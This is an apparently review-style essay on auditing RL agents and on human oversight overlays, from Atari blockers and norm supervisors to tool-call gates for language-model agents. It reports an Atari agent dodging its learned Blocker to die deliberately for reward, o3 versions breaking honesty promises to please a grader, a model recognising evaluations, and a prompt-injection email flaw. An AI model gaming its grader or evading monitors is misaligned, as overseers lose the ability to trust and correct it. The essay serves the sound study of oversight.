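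VIPER also gives more weight to states where a mistake would lose more reward, measured by the gap between the network's best and worst Q-values. In the Atari game Pong, the resulting tree achieved a perfect score with 769 nodes, compared with 7,967 nodes without the weighting.

Bastani and colleagues built these trees so that software could prove things about them. In a toy version of Pong, a tree with 31 nodes played 50 perfect games, but the verification software found that it could miss a ball that started near the edge of the screen. The original network did not fail in that case, though it may have had other failures. The researchers added a node to the tree to correct the mistake, and the software then proved that the tree never loses. The proof applies only to the tree, so it helps a company only if the tree replaces the network.

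Researchers usually test how faithful a copy is by measuring the percentage of states in which it chooses the same action as the original, as *ReShap* (2026) and *Interpret Policies in Deep Reinforcement Learning using SILVER with RL-Guided Labeling* (2025) do. Bastani and colleagues prove that this measure can be badly misleading. In their example, the best route goes left along a corridor and turns off just before the end. A policy that always goes left agrees with the best policy at every step except the turn but earns nothing, while one that always goes right disagrees at nearly every step but reaches another exit and earns almost as much reward as the best policy.

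The same problem affects an audit of Pac-Man. A tree that matches the policy in 98% of states disagrees with it at about three steps in a 150-step game. The hungry policy eats fewer than two ghosts per game, so the tree could be wrong at the steps that matter for the rule.

A good score does not show that a copy is faithful either. In the SILVER study, the tree extracted from a Ms. Pac-Man policy played better than the policy, so the two can't have made the same choices throughout. The study then had people predict the tree's actions, which tests whether they understood the tree, not the original policy. *ORCAID* (2026), which presents a method for policies that output quantities, reports errors in copying the actions separately from the reward, which is more useful.

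A model that closely matches a policy on recorded states can still behave differently when it is in control. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Physics-Aware Policy Distillation* (2026) describes a decision tree that copied a network balancing a pole on a cart. Given the same states, the tree chose forces close to the network's. When the tree controlled the cart, it switched rapidly between pushing one way and the other, while the network pushed smoothly.

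Large trees also fail as practical explanations. *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that software can always trace the conditions that led a VIPER tree to an action, but people cannot work through a deep tree unaided.

### Saliency maps

A saliency map colours the parts of an image that most affect a network's output. One method is to blur a small region, measure how much the output changes, and repeat across the image. If the area around a ghost is highlighted, blurring that area changes the output, but this doesn't establish that Pac-Man is chasing the ghost or fleeing from it.

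Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, found 46 claims about game-playing agents that rested on saliency maps, only three of which had further experimental support. They then tested some typical claims by changing the game. In Amidar, a game similar to Pac-Man, the maps often highlighted the score display as strongly as the player's character, which suggested that the agent used the score to find its way. When they altered the displayed score in four ways, the agent played worse by different amounts, but the maps hardly changed, so they did not reveal how much the agent depended on the score. The maps also did not highlight nearby enemies more than distant ones.

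One common test of faithfulness, described in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026), compares the change that an explanation predicts with the change that occurs. Suppose a map attributes 60 points of the Q-value of moving north to the scared ghost. If deleting the ghost lowers the value from 310 to 300, the predicted drop is 60 and the actual drop is 10. The squared error is (60 − 10)² = 2,500, and the test averages such errors over many changes to the input.

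The result depends on how the tester deletes the ghost. Covering it with a grey patch produces an image unlike those the network was trained on, so the network's response may reveal little about how it treats ghosts. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026), which studies maps for breast scans, reports that the results of such tests depend on the size of the changed regions and on what replaces them. Deleting the ghost from the game state avoids unnatural images but requires a simulator.

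Maier, Bayer and Krauss (2026) make a more basic objection in *A Differentiable Atari VCS*, that explanations can't be checked because nobody knows a network's true reasons. Agreement between a tree and a network shows only that their outputs match. Maier and colleagues therefore rebuilt the Atari console in software so that explanation methods can be tested on a complex system whose workings are fully known. Their version reproduces all 64 supported games exactly, but so far they have published only a small demonstration, without comparing methods. A method that failed such a test would be hard to trust, but one that passed could still fail on a neural network.

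### Summaries of behaviour

A summary shows a person selected moments from an agent's games. The HIGHLIGHTS algorithm, as *From Actions to Words* (2025) describes it, picks the states with the greatest importance:

I(s) = max Q(s, a) − min Q(s, a), taken over the available actions

The earlier position, with Q-values of 310 for north and 190 for south, has an importance of 120. The corridor between two ghosts, where the values ranged from 205 to 285, has an importance of only 80, even though every move there breaks a rule. The algorithm ranks states by how much the policy's Q-values differ between actions, which may not reflect what matters to an auditor. For an audit, it would be better to select the steps at which the overlay changed the policy's choice.

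In *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification*, Towers, Du and colleagues (2025) tested whether explanations help people identify an agent's goal. They trained four Ms. Pac-Man agents with different goals: eating dots, eating energy pills and ghosts, surviving, and losing a life as fast as possible. They showed 100 people explanations of the agents' decisions and asked them to guess the goals. Random guessing would be right 25% of the time.

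| Explanation | Correct guesses |
|---|---|
| Video of the agent in a similar situation during training | 53.0% |
| Description of the rewards the agent expects | 34.9% |
| Description of the agent's next action | 28.7% |
| Saliency map | 22.5% |

Only the videos helped with more than one goal. The descriptions of expected rewards helped mainly with the agent whose goal was to lose a life, because its rewards were the only negative ones. With saliency maps, the most common guess was wrong for all four goals. People were often overconfident, and how well they said they understood an explanation was unrelated to how often they were right. An auditor's sense of understanding a policy is therefore poor evidence that they understand it.

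### Identical records from different policies

In *Translating the Rashomon Effect to Sequential Decision-Making Tasks*, Gross, Betten and Spieker (2025) show that even a complete record may not identify the policy that produced it. They trained 100 networks to copy the same expert taxi driver, who had to complete five jobs without running out of fuel. Using a model checker, which works through every possible course of events, they established that 82 of the networks behaved identically on this task, so no one could distinguish those networks from a log of five-job trips, however long.

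Saliency maps ranked the inputs differently for many of these networks. Some gave more weight to the fuel level and others to the taxi's position. Given the problems with saliency maps, this alone would be weak evidence, but the networks also behaved differently when the task changed. With seven jobs instead of five, a group of five networks completed the task with probabilities of 0%, 100%, 0%, 17.6% and 94%. The expert's training data included no more than five jobs, so nothing in it required the networks to behave alike with seven.

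### What an auditor can conclude

Suppose an auditor has a valid record of 1000 Pac-Man games, a tree extracted from the policy, and the supervisor's proofs.

The record shows what happened in those games, as long as the recorder logged them accurately. If it includes the Q-values of forbidden actions, it also shows how often one of them had the highest value, but only in the states the policy reached. In a new maze, the policy may behave differently, as the taxis did when they had more jobs.

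The extracted tree makes predictions about such states, but an auditor should trust them only as far as the tree's test results justify. The auditor should run those tests on the states the rule concerns, such as positions next to scared ghosts, because a high average over all states is not enough.

The proof shows that the norm base forbade a move, given the labels in the record. Anyone with the same theorem prover can rerun it. A wrong label or a badly drafted norm can also produce a valid proof, so the auditor has to check the labels and norms separately. When the supervisor permits a move, the auditor can infer only that the supervisor found no ban.

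The record does not explain why the policy preferred north. To investigate, the auditor can load the saved policy, move the ghost elsewhere in the maze, and recalculate the Q-values. If north still ranks first, the ghost was not needed to produce that choice. If north drops to third, the ghost probably mattered, and the auditor can then make it a normal ghost to test whether the 200 points made north attractive.

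## How does human feedback get back into the rules and the learning?

Suppose an auditor finds that Pac-Man ate a ghost when both entered a power pellet's cell at the same moment, and that the supervisor allowed the move. The team can train the enforcement component to block moves like this, add a norm about power pellets to the norm base, or change the reward so that the policy learns to avoid such moves. The choice determines which situations the correction affects and whether people can read it afterwards.

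### A classifier that copies the overseer

The most direct feedback comes from a person who watches the agent and stops it. Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017), in *Trial without Error*, tested whether a program could learn to do this job. Their method has three phases:

1. A person watches an untrained agent play a slowed-down game. When the agent proposes an unacceptable action, the person substitutes a safe one, and the agent receives a penalty. Software stores every state and proposed action, with a label for whether the person blocked it.
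2. The game pauses while a neural network, the "Blocker", learns to predict these labels.
3. The Blocker takes over from the person, and the agent trains at full speed. The Blocker stays on permanently.

The Blocker scores each action and blocks any that score above a threshold. Allowing a catastrophe is much worse than blocking a harmless action, so the threshold starts very low and rises only until the agent can learn the game.

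Saunders and colleagues chose one kind of catastrophe in each of three Atari games: moving the paddle near the bottom of the screen in Pong, shooting the agent's own defensive barriers in Space Invaders, and losing a life on the first level of Road Runner. Two of the researchers oversaw the agents for 4.5 hours per game. Without oversight, the agents caused more than 10,000 catastrophes in each game. With it, they caused none in Pong or Space Invaders and still played well. In Road Runner, the agent still died, but about once every 10,000 frames instead of once every 200.

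An agent can avoid each of the three catastrophes at the last moment, so the overseer only had to recognise them. A car approaching a cliff would be harder, because the overseer would have to step in while it still looked safe.

In Road Runner, the agent could earn more points on the first level than on the second, and dying at the right moment let it repeat part of the first. An early Blocker stopped the usual way of doing this, but after 16 million frames the agent learned to run along the top edge of the screen to the corner and wait there for the Coyote to kill it. The Blocker had presumably seen too little of that part of the screen, and the death rate rose almost to that of an agent without oversight. Saunders and colleagues then spent 20 minutes correcting wrong labels among the 20,000 training frames. The retrained Blocker let through 0.0001 deaths per frame instead of 0.002, which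 shows that a Blocker is very sensitive to mistakes by the person it copies.

A Blocker can also protect agents other than the one it learned from. The Pong Blocker stopped every catastrophe by agents with different designs, including one that had previously earned rewards for entering the forbidden zone.

### Why the penalty alone kept failing

For comparison, Saunders and colleagues trained agents that received the penalty for a catastrophe but could still cause one once the human overseer had left. In Pong and Road Runner, these agents never stopped causing catastrophes, even though the penalty outweighed any reward they could earn in a game.

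In Pong, the reason was that the agent forgot the penalty. Once it had learned to avoid the forbidden zone, it stopped going there, so its recent experience contained no examples of the penalty. The network kept changing as it learned from other situations, and eventually the agent tried the forbidden move again. Even after the agent had mastered Pong, the probability it gave to a catastrophic action varied between one in a billion and three in ten.

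To check this explanation, they counted how often a fully trained agent under the Blocker still attempted a catastrophe:

| | Agent chooses partly at random | Agent always takes its most probable action |
|---|---|---|
| Learning continues | 0.012 attempts per game | 0.079 attempts per game |
| Learning switched off | 0.003 attempts per game | 0 attempts per game |

Removing the randomness did not help while the agent was still learning, but switching off learning did. The earlier concern that a compliant policy may forget its rule is therefore justified for at least one algorithm in one game, even without a new task. This is a good reason to keep the enforcement component on while the policy is still learning.

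### The cost of watching

Saunders and colleagues estimate the overseer's working time with a simple formula:

time = seconds per observation × observations per catastrophe × catastrophes needed

In Pong, the overseer needed 0.8 seconds per observation, the agent attempted a catastrophe about once every 166 observations, and the Blocker needed 120 examples of these attempts. The overseer therefore had to spend about 16,000 seconds, or 4.4 hours.

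The figure of 166 was so low because the untrained agent made many mistakes, and examples take longer to collect as an agent improves. Once it had learned to avoid the zone, it attempted a catastrophe only about once in 100,000 observations. At that rate, collecting 120 examples to teach a single, very simple rule would take 9.6 million seconds, or about 110 days without a break.

Other games would take more of a person's time, even with an untrained agent. In Montezuma's Revenge, a designer might want to forbid walking off ledges. An agent of that time could need 100 million frames to reach all the rooms that have ledges, and watching those frames would take a person at least a year.

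They suggest using agents that deliberately look for catastrophes early on, or calling the person only when the agent enters an unfamiliar situation. They tested neither idea. The second needs a detector that never misses a new kind of danger, which is almost as hard to build as the Blocker.

### Learning from interventions on robots

Researchers who train robots now use interventions, in which a person takes over the controls, mainly to improve the policy and only partly to prevent accidents. *BEE* (2026) describes several ways of using them. Some methods train the policy to imitate the correction, some give the corrected stretches extra weight in training, and others treat the takeover itself as information about how good the robot's behaviour was. The well-known system HIL-SERL stores the corrections both with the human demonstrations and with the robot's own experience, according to *UniIntervene++*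 (2026).

The Blocker's training treated the overseer's decisions as correct, but recent work on robots gives reasons to doubt that assumption. For *Q-OIL* (2026), eight people with experience of operating robots supervised a simulated robot on three tasks while it learned. The researchers used a reference estimate of each action's value to compare every correction with what the robot had been about to do. The person's action was better in only 51.8% to 69.9% of corrections. Every participant was also less efficient when intervening than when demonstrating the task from the start. *Q-OIL* therefore uses corrections as soft guidance and does not force the policy to copy them.

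Some robots are especially hard to operate by remote control, so human interventions can be poor examples to learn from. *ROVE* (2026), which deals with humanoid robots, treats interventions as a mixture of good and bad examples. It cites earlier work on robot hands in which human takeover caused abrupt jumps in the hand's position. SiLRI, an existing method, estimates how noisy the person's corrections are and sets a limit on imitation for each state. *BEE* argues that a single limit per state is too coarse because a correction may be reliable in one dimension of the movement but not in another. For instance, a person might move the gripper to the right place but turn it to a poor angle. *OHP-RL* (2026) avoids imitation and uses interventions as preference signals that steer policy updates.

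An overlay that learns from interventions also needs the reason for each one. Participants in the *Q-OIL* study tended to step in when the robot was making no progress, not only when it was doing something wrong. An overlay that treated every intervention as a sign of a forbidden action might learn to forbid slowness. A short reason in the decision record, such as "unsafe" or "stuck", would prevent this.

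The timing of feedback also matters, because many robot policies plan a short sequence of movements at once, and the robot may have carried out half of a bad plan before the operator notices. In *Correct Robots Before They Make Mistakes* (2026), a mixed-reality display shows the operator the planned motion in the real workspace, so the operator can take over before the error happens. The software pairs each rejected plan with the correction that replaced it, matching their starting position and length of time. Each pair is more informative than a block because it contains both the wrong action and a better one. An overlay that records proposed and executed actions already has the same kind of data.

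All of this still requires a person who pays attention. *One Demonstration Is Enough for Real-World Robotic Reinforcement Learning* (Liu and colleagues, 2026) calls this the "human bottleneck", because fatigue, slow reactions and cost limit how long and how widely robots can train. *UniIntervene++* gives most of the work to a second learned agent, which decides when to take over, what to do and when to return control, with a person as backup. This saves human effort, but the second agent learns at the same time as the policy it corrects, and human judgement enters only when the person steps in.

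### Corrections as small software releases

If the enforcement component is separate from the policy, a team can also correct it the way software companies fix bugs. *The Alignment Flywheel* (Malomgré and Simoens, 2026) describes such a process. Its Safety Oracle gives each proposed action a safety score and estimates its own uncertainty. An enforcement layer then allows the action, blocks it, requests a revised proposal or escalates it for review. If the uncertainty is too high, or reviewers have examined too few cases of that kind, the system does not act.

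Possible failures go into a queue. Reviewers, who may be people or programs, check each one against the written norms and group the confirmed ones by type. Others prepare a correction and test that it doesn't break anything that worked before. The correction goes out as a signed, numbered update that operators can undo, and the policy stays the same throughout.

Malomgré and Simoens demonstrate this with an assistant that drafts replies to hospital patients. They used 15 fixed cases:

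| | Allowed | Blocked | Escalated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before any update | 6 | 0 | 9 |
| After the first update | 6 | 3 | 6 |
| After the second update | 9 | 6 | 0 |

In another demonstration, a learned scoring function wrongly gave credit to 4,927 points on a grid of 8,000. Twelve updates removed all these errors and left the 783 correctly accepted points untouched.

Both demonstrations tested the corrections on the same cases that had revealed the faults. The figures therefore show that the process can run from start to finish, but they give little evidence of how it would handle new failures. Malomgré and Simoens present the demonstrations as a test of the architecture, not of its safety, and leave the cost of human review for later work.

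### From violation report to new norm

A Blocker can't explain its decisions, because the labels it learned from contained no reasons. A correction to the norm base stays readable.

Neufeld and colleagues made such a correction to their Pac-Man rules after finding, in the supervisor's saved violation reports, four points in the maze where Pac-Man might be unable to comply. They added a norm that forbids entering "danger", and constitutive norms that define it. Moving north counts as entering danger if one of these points is in range to the north and a ghost is in range of that point. Pac-Man may therefore still pass through these points when no ghost is near.

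With the new norm, the number of protected blue ghosts eaten in 100 games fell from one to none, which is too small a change to prove much. In this process, software collected the evidence, while people noticed the pattern, worked out what the locations had in common and drafted the definitions.

Pac-Man also won fewer games with the new norm, 87% compared with 94% before, although a difference of this size across 100 games could be chance. A trial run of a new norm should therefore measure both how often the agent breaks the rules and how well it does its job.

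### Feedback that gives a reason

Dargasz (2025), in *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture*, automates the drafting of norms. A "moral judge" watches the agent and, when the agent acts wrongly, returns the obligation it should have followed and the fact that gave rise to that obligation. An algorithm turns these into a norm.

In the test environment, a robot has to deliver a package across a narrow bridge. People may be standing on the bridge, and the robot can push them into the water if it collides with them. Other people may fall in from the shore, and they drown unless the robot pulls them out. Two norms are relevant:

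- If someone is on the bridge, do not push them off.
- If someone is in the water, rescue them.

The agent starts with an empty norm base. At each step, it does the following:

1. The labelling function reports the relevant facts, such as "someone is in the water".
2. The agent finds the norms that apply and checks whether it can satisfy all of them. Two norms conflict if no available action complies with both.
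3. If two norms conflict, the agent follows the one with priority. If neither has priority, it picks one at random.
4. If the chosen norm sets a goal, such as a rescue, a separate policy trained for that goal takes control. If the norm only forbids something, a shield removes the forbidden actions and the delivery policy picks from the rest.
5. If the judge objects, the agent adds a norm linking the judge's reason to the judge's obligation, unless it already has one. It then ranks this norm above all the norms it had just followed.

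Suppose the agent already has a norm against pushing people off the bridge and a norm to rescue people from the water, but no priority between them. Someone is standing directly below it on the bridge, and someone else is drowning on the far side. The only move towards the drowning person would push the other one off the bridge. The agent randomly chooses to follow the ban on pushing and moves left. The judge replies that it should have carried out a rescue because someone was in the water. The agent already has the rescue norm, so it only adds the priority. The next time these two norms conflict, it will go to the rescue.

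A single reply settles every later conflict between the two norms, so this method needs very little feedback, but a mistaken reply also carries over to all of those conflicts. In the published algorithm, the agent only adds priorities and never removes them. If a second judge preferred the ban on pushing, each norm would end up ranked above the other, and the algorithm has no step to resolve this.

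### What the bridge agent did

Dargasz trained the agent's networks and then let a judge correct it for 100 episodes. The judge was a program with fixed rules, including that a rescue takes priority over not pushing. The agent learned both norms and the priority. Dargasz also trained a second agent in the usual way, with a reward that combined the delivery, the rescues and a penalty for pushing. Each agent then played 1,000 episodes:

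| | Agent with reasons | Agent with combined reward |
|---|---|---|
| Packages delivered | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Episodes with someone in the water | 631 | 874 |
| Of these, episodes with a successful rescue | 631 | 874 |
| Episodes in which the agent pushed someone off the bridge | 44 | 0 |

The agent with reasons pushed people only in the 44 episodes in which its norms conflicted, as the judge had taught it. But the other agent found a better solution by waiting one step until the person on the bridge had moved on, and it still reached the drowning person in time. It also learned where people tended to fall in and waited there, whereas the agent with reasons often finished its delivery before anyone fell.

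The agent with reasons could not find this solution because it checks whether norms conflict one step at a time. Its rescue policy names exactly one correct action in each state, so waiting for a single step counts as failing to rescue. The agent therefore treats "rescue" and "do not push" as conflicting, although it could satisfy both over two steps.

Dargasz defends the result, arguing that it was reasonable to put the rescue first because the judge did not know how long people could stay afloat or how likely a collision was to push someone in. That priority still applies when the circumstances change, whereas the other agent had learned the exact timing of one simulation.

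Further tests show the limits of this defence. Dargasz started 1,000 episodes in the conflict described above, with a 50% chance that a collision pushes the person off the bridge. When a person in the water had a 10% chance of drowning at each step, the agent pushed someone in 456 times and completed the rescue 761 times. When the chance of drowning rose to 30%, it pushed someone in 450 times and completed only 413 rescues. A judge who saw these figures might well reverse the priority. Dargasz hesitates to show them to the judge because they reflect the probabilities of one simulation. But in a real deployment such probabilities would be morally relevant, and a judge can't take them into account without learning the outcomes.

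The tests also showed that the judge and the agent interpreted the same norms differently. The judge took the ban on pushing to mean staying off the bridge while anyone was on it, but the agent's network had learned only to avoid the push itself, because that was what its training penalised. Similarly, the judge expected the agent to rescue whoever had fallen in first, but the agent went to the nearest person. The judge therefore kept objecting even though the agent already had the right norms in the right order, and the agent ignored the objections. Such feedback can correct norms and priorities, but not what the agent has learned a norm to mean in practice. Correcting that would have required changing the training reward, which Dargasz wrote separately.

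### The therapist in GRACE

GRACE, the architecture that Jahn and colleagues propose, generalizes the same idea, and the bridge agent was one of its early implementations. A Moral Advisor comments on individual cases, naming the action that was wrong, the type of action it expected and the reason.

One example of how GRACE works is an AI therapist with two norms. It must keep sensitive data confidential, and it should follow a patient's explicit wishes, which take priority. A patient writes that they are going to the park and will hurt themselves. The patient's location is sensitive, so the therapist keeps it confidential and does nothing. The advisor objects that the therapist should have reported the danger because the harm was foreseeable. GRACE adds a norm to report foreseeable harm and ranks it above confidentiality.

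Then the patient sends the same message with a request not to intervene. The duty to report conflicts with the patient's wish, and nobody has ranked these two norms. GRACE treats both options as permitted and leaves the choice to the learned agent, which may choose by estimating the risk or by judging which option better serves its task. The earlier feedback settled only the easier case, so the component that the architecture was supposed to govern decides the harder one. A stricter design could refer unranked conflicts to a person.

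GRACE also improves on the bridge agent because it can trace a mistake to its source. When the advisor objects to an action, the module that holds the norms checks whether it had permitted that action. If it had, the norms need to change. Otherwise, the agent ignored the norms and the final check failed to stop it, so the final check needs correcting.

Jahn and colleagues have not yet tested how well the system takes advice from human overseers. The bridge experiment doesn't show this, since its judge was a program that never contradicted itself.

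### Comparisons and reward models

When a norm is hard to put into words, people can judge examples instead. Retzlaff, Das and colleagues (2024) list the main options in *Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*. People can rate the agent's behaviour, advise it on actions, choose between alternatives or demonstrate the task. Choosing between alternatives became widespread in training chatbots such as ChatGPT.

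People first compare pairs of examples and say which one they prefer. A neural network called the reward model then learns to predict these choices, and reinforcement learning trains the policy to maximise the reward model's output.

The reward model gives each example a number R. A common formula turns the difference between two numbers into the probability that a person prefers A to B:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(R(A) − R(B)))

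Suppose Pac-Man turns away from a scared ghost in clip A and eats it in clip B. If the reward model gives A a value of 2 and B a value of 1, it predicts that 73% of people prefer A. If 90% of raters chose A, training moves the two values further apart.

Nobody has to define "eating" or choose the size of a penalty, but the norm is hidden in the reward model, where nobody can read or edit it. Like the penalties discussed earlier, the learned reward discourages an action without preventing it.

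The formula also hides disagreement. If 60% of choices favour A, the difference between the values settles at about 0.41. The result is the same whether every rater was undecided or three in five were certain that Pac-Man must not eat ghosts and the others were certain that he may. The first case calls for better examples and the second for a decision about the rule, but telling them apart requires a log of each person's answers.

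### How consistent are the raters?

In *Governance Challenges in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Alsagheer, Kamal and colleagues (2025) grouped ten people by their scores on a 20-question reasoning test. They then asked them to judge whether an AI model's answers to reasoning questions were correct, and later to judge the same answers again. High scorers gave the same verdict both times in 92% of cases, while low scorers did so in 45%, no better than chance. Compared with an expert's answers, high scorers were wrong 8% of the time and low scorers 34%.

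This evidence is weak because it comes from only ten people and a single doctoral student wrote all the expert answers. The test that sorted the participants also resembled the task, so it is unsurprising that those who did well on one did well on the other. The paper once calls the better group legal experts, which does not match its own description of the participants.

Alsagheer and colleagues recommend testing raters in advance, checking their consistency regularly, and giving reliable raters more weight. They tested none of these measures, but a calculation supports weighting, at least where right answers exist. If raters make mistakes independently, the best weight for a rater who is right with probability p is ln(p / (1 − p)). A rater who is right 92% of the time gets a weight of 2.44, and one who is right 66% of the time gets 0.66. The more reliable rater should therefore outvote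 three of the less reliable ones, even if all three agree. A majority vote among three raters who are each right 66% of the time would be right only 73% of the time.

The calculation needs a known answer to measure reliability, because a rater who always makes the same mistake is perfectly consistent. For a norm such as "treat patients with respect", there may be no agreed answer. Screening raters with a reasoning test would then mainly narrow the range of people whose views count. Alsagheer and colleagues warn against a narrow range, since companies often hire raters in a few low-wage countries.

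### Approval by habit

A person who approves hundreds of harmless actions in a row may stop looking closely, and the presence of an AI system can make this worse. *Implementation of Human-AI Interaction in Reinforcement Learning* (Xiao, Wang et al., 2025) describes a study in which people relied too much on advice simply because it was labelled "AI-generated", even when it contradicted the evidence or their own correct judgement. A reviewer who sees an overlay's verdict before forming an opinion faces a similar risk.

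An overseer's inattention does more damage when approvals become training data. In the Atari experiments, every action that the overseer did not block counted as safe, so a momentary lapse let one catastrophe through and also trained the Blocker to allow similar ones.

One remedy is to monitor the reviewers. Xiao and colleagues cite an experiment by Okamura and Yamada in which a system tracked how much people relied on it and alerted them when they seemed to trust it too much or too little. The alerts helped them adjust. An overlay could do something similar by mixing in cases with known answers and measuring how many a reviewer gets wrong. It could also hide its own verdict until the reviewer has given theirs. Both measures take more human time, and a shortage of it is often the reason for the habit.

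### Who is entitled to judge?

Even careful and consistent feedback needs someone with the authority to give it. In the Atari experiments, the researchers decided what counted as a catastrophe, and in the bridge experiment, a program applied a priority that Dargasz had chosen. Neither choice affected anyone outside the laboratory.

Jahn and colleagues allow the Moral Advisor, which has the final say, to be a user, an overseer, a committee of experts, a set of principles agreed in a public process, or a mixture of these. The choice would matter a great deal in the therapist example. The therapist may learn never to report a risk against the patient's wishes if the patient is the advisor, or to report every risk if the clinic is. The method records both outcomes equally clearly, so the designers have to choose the advisor before the first correction.

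Alsagheer and colleagues suggest that decentralised online organisations could recruit, rank and pay raters, using a blockchain to keep the records. Such a system might show who made each judgement, but it would not give the people affected by a hospital robot a reason to accept those judges. A norm base has an advantage over a reward model here, because someone who disagrees with a rule can at least find it and see who added it.

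### When the learner studies its grader

Feedback can go wrong even if the raters are careful and authorised to judge. A capable model may learn to do what earns reward from its grader, the automated process that scores its outputs, instead of what its developers want. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues call this reward-seeking in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026). It is hard to detect because both aims lead to the same behaviour as long as the grader rewards what the developers want.

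They therefore changed what models believed about the grader. They took earlier and later versions of OpenAI's o3 model from a training run without safety training, and made two copies of each. One copy learned from invented documents that the grader rewards finishing the task, while OpenAI's leadership values honesty. The other copy learned the reverse. Then each copy faced a task that it could complete only by breaking a promise to be honest. The table shows how often it broke the promise:

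| | Copy that believes the grader rewards finishing | Copy that believes the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier version | 40% | 24% |
| Later version | 87% | 9% |

The gap grew from 16 to 78 percentage points, so the later version's honesty depended mostly on what it expected the grader to reward. Across 14 coding tests, the grader's supposed preferences also gained influence during training, while the balance between other parties, such as users and developers, changed little. The trend varied between tests, and all the versions were of one model that had not yet received safety training. A separate experiment with an open model, gpt-oss-120b, had a similar result. Its behaviour shifted towards the grader's supposed preferences by an average of 33 percentage points before training that taught it to cheat on tests, and by 86 points afterwards.

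An overlay acts as a grader when its verdicts are used to train a policy. The Road Runner agent found the Blocker's weak spot through trial and error over millions of frames. A model with beliefs about how its grader works could look for weak spots deliberately.

More feedback of the same kind may not solve the problem. If developers train against a misbehaviour, the model may only learn that the grader penalises it in that situation. A model that correctly predicts what the grader rewards earns full reward, so training has nothing to correct. Inoculation prompting is a partial remedy. The training instructions openly permit the unwanted behaviour that the grader happens to reward, so the model is following its instructions and is less likely to learn to go against them. Højmark and colleagues note that this can still have undesirable effects in other situations.

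They also recommend measuring reward-seeking throughout training, but ordinary tests are a poor way to do this. When they stated the grader's preference openly in the task, some models recognised the test, and one sided with the users because it expected the graders to reward that choice.

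## Do these methods work for language-model agents?

A language-model agent pursues a goal by writing text and calling tools, which are programs that send emails, search databases or place orders. Its policy is a language model that developers train first on large amounts of text and then partly by reinforcement learning. An overlay can still check each proposed action before it takes effect, but it lacks much of what the Pac-Man overlays relied on.

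### What an overlay loses

A shield needs a model with a finite number of states. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (Qi, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes language-model agents with a partially observable Markov decision process, in which the agent receives only observations and has to infer the true state. For an office agent, that state includes the conversation, every document it might open and other companies' databases. Nobody can list all these states, so software can't work out in advance which ones lead to trouble.

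The list of actions is open-ended too. Pac-Man has five moves, but a call to an email tool can contain any text, and developers can add new tools at any time. A language model doesn't normally rank alternative calls the way Q-values rank moves, so when an overlay blocks a call, it usually reports the block to the model, which then proposes something else.

With language-model agents, some labels no longer come from exact data. A purchase amount is a field in the call, but no field shows whether an email contains personal data, so deciding this usually takes another learned model. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier of this kind, which blocks a tool call and alerts a person if a model seems to be trying to escape its test environment.

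The agent also reads text written by strangers, some of it hostile. In a prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in a document or email, hoping the model will follow them. Qi and colleagues cite a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, since fixed, that let a specially written email expose confidential data without the user clicking anything.

### One purchase order

Besanson (2026), in *SARC*, gives a worked example of a rule for tool calls. The name stands for state, action space, reward and constraints, and the framework makes constraints an explicit part of an agent's specification. The example starts from the EU AI Act's requirement of human oversight. Suppose an employee asks an agent to buy laptops for €62,000:

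1. The model proposes a call to the purchasing tool, with the amount and the supplier's number.
2. Before the tool runs, a component called the Pre-Action Gate checks the name of the tool and the amount. The rule applies to any purchase order of €50,000 or more.
3. The gate holds the order and sends it to the purchasing managers, who have 600 seconds to decide.
4. If a manager approves the order, it goes ahead. If a manager refuses, the model has to plan again. If a manager cuts the order to €45,000, the gate runs its checks again on the new version. If nobody answers in time, the overlay refuses the order and ends the run.
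5. The log records on whose behalf the agent acted, which agents planned and made the call, the tool, the authority for using it, the rule and the manager's decision.

An order for €12,000 from an established supplier would go straight through. If the supplier were on a sanctions list, the purchasing tool would reject an order of any size.

The time limit works only if there are enough managers. Besanson's sample specification assumes two managers who take six minutes per case on average, with exponentially distributed times. Under that assumption, a manager who starts at once still needs more than ten minutes in about 19% of cases, and the overlay would refuse those orders by default. When the managers are busy for a share ρ of their time, orders also have to queue:

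average wait = 6ρ² / (1 − ρ²) minutes

At ρ = 0.42, the figure in Besanson's simulation, the average wait is a little over a minute. At ρ = 0.79, the average wait is ten minutes, and about 35% of orders would wait longer than that and time out before anyone looked at them. Adding rules that require approval therefore means hiring more people or refusing more orders.

### Where three designs intervene

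*Governance by Construction for Generalist Agents* (Shlomov, Shoham and colleagues, 2026) describes the rule system in CUGA, IBM's open-source agent for office work. The third design is the Runtime Governance Layer for robots from *Harnessing Embodied Agents*.

| | SARC | CUGA's rule system | Runtime Governance Layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where it intervenes | Before, during and after each tool call | On the user's request, in the model's instructions, in the tool descriptions, before listed tools run, and on the final answer | Before the robot starts a skill and while the skill runs |
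| What it can do | Block, interrupt, slow down, or ask a person | Block the request, add instructions, wait for approval, or reformat the answer | Allow, modify, deny or escalate, and later pause, stop or undo |
| How it recognises a case | Exact conditions, mostly on the fields of the call | Keywords, similarity in meaning, and a list of tools that need approval | Declared permissions, numerical limits and sensor readings |
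| What it logs | State before and after, the action, each rule checked and its result, and the chain of people and agents responsible | Explanation traces | Proposals, decisions, sensor data, alerts, human interventions and outcomes |

SARC decides where in the agent's loop to check each rule based on the rule's type. It checks hard rules before the agent acts. It can check soft rules, which the agent may break for a penalty, afterwards. For example, once an agent's spending over 24 hours passes €475,000, the overlay makes it wait before placing further orders. Besanson also advises against asking a second language model whether an action is acceptable, because such checks are slow and as unpredictable as the model they are supposed to control.

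The SARC log is also the most useful to an auditor. A short program compares it with the specification to test whether the overlay checked every applicable rule at a permitted place and gave the prescribed response. It also checks on whose authority the overlay acted. The program doesn't need the model or its prompts, but it has the same limits as any log.

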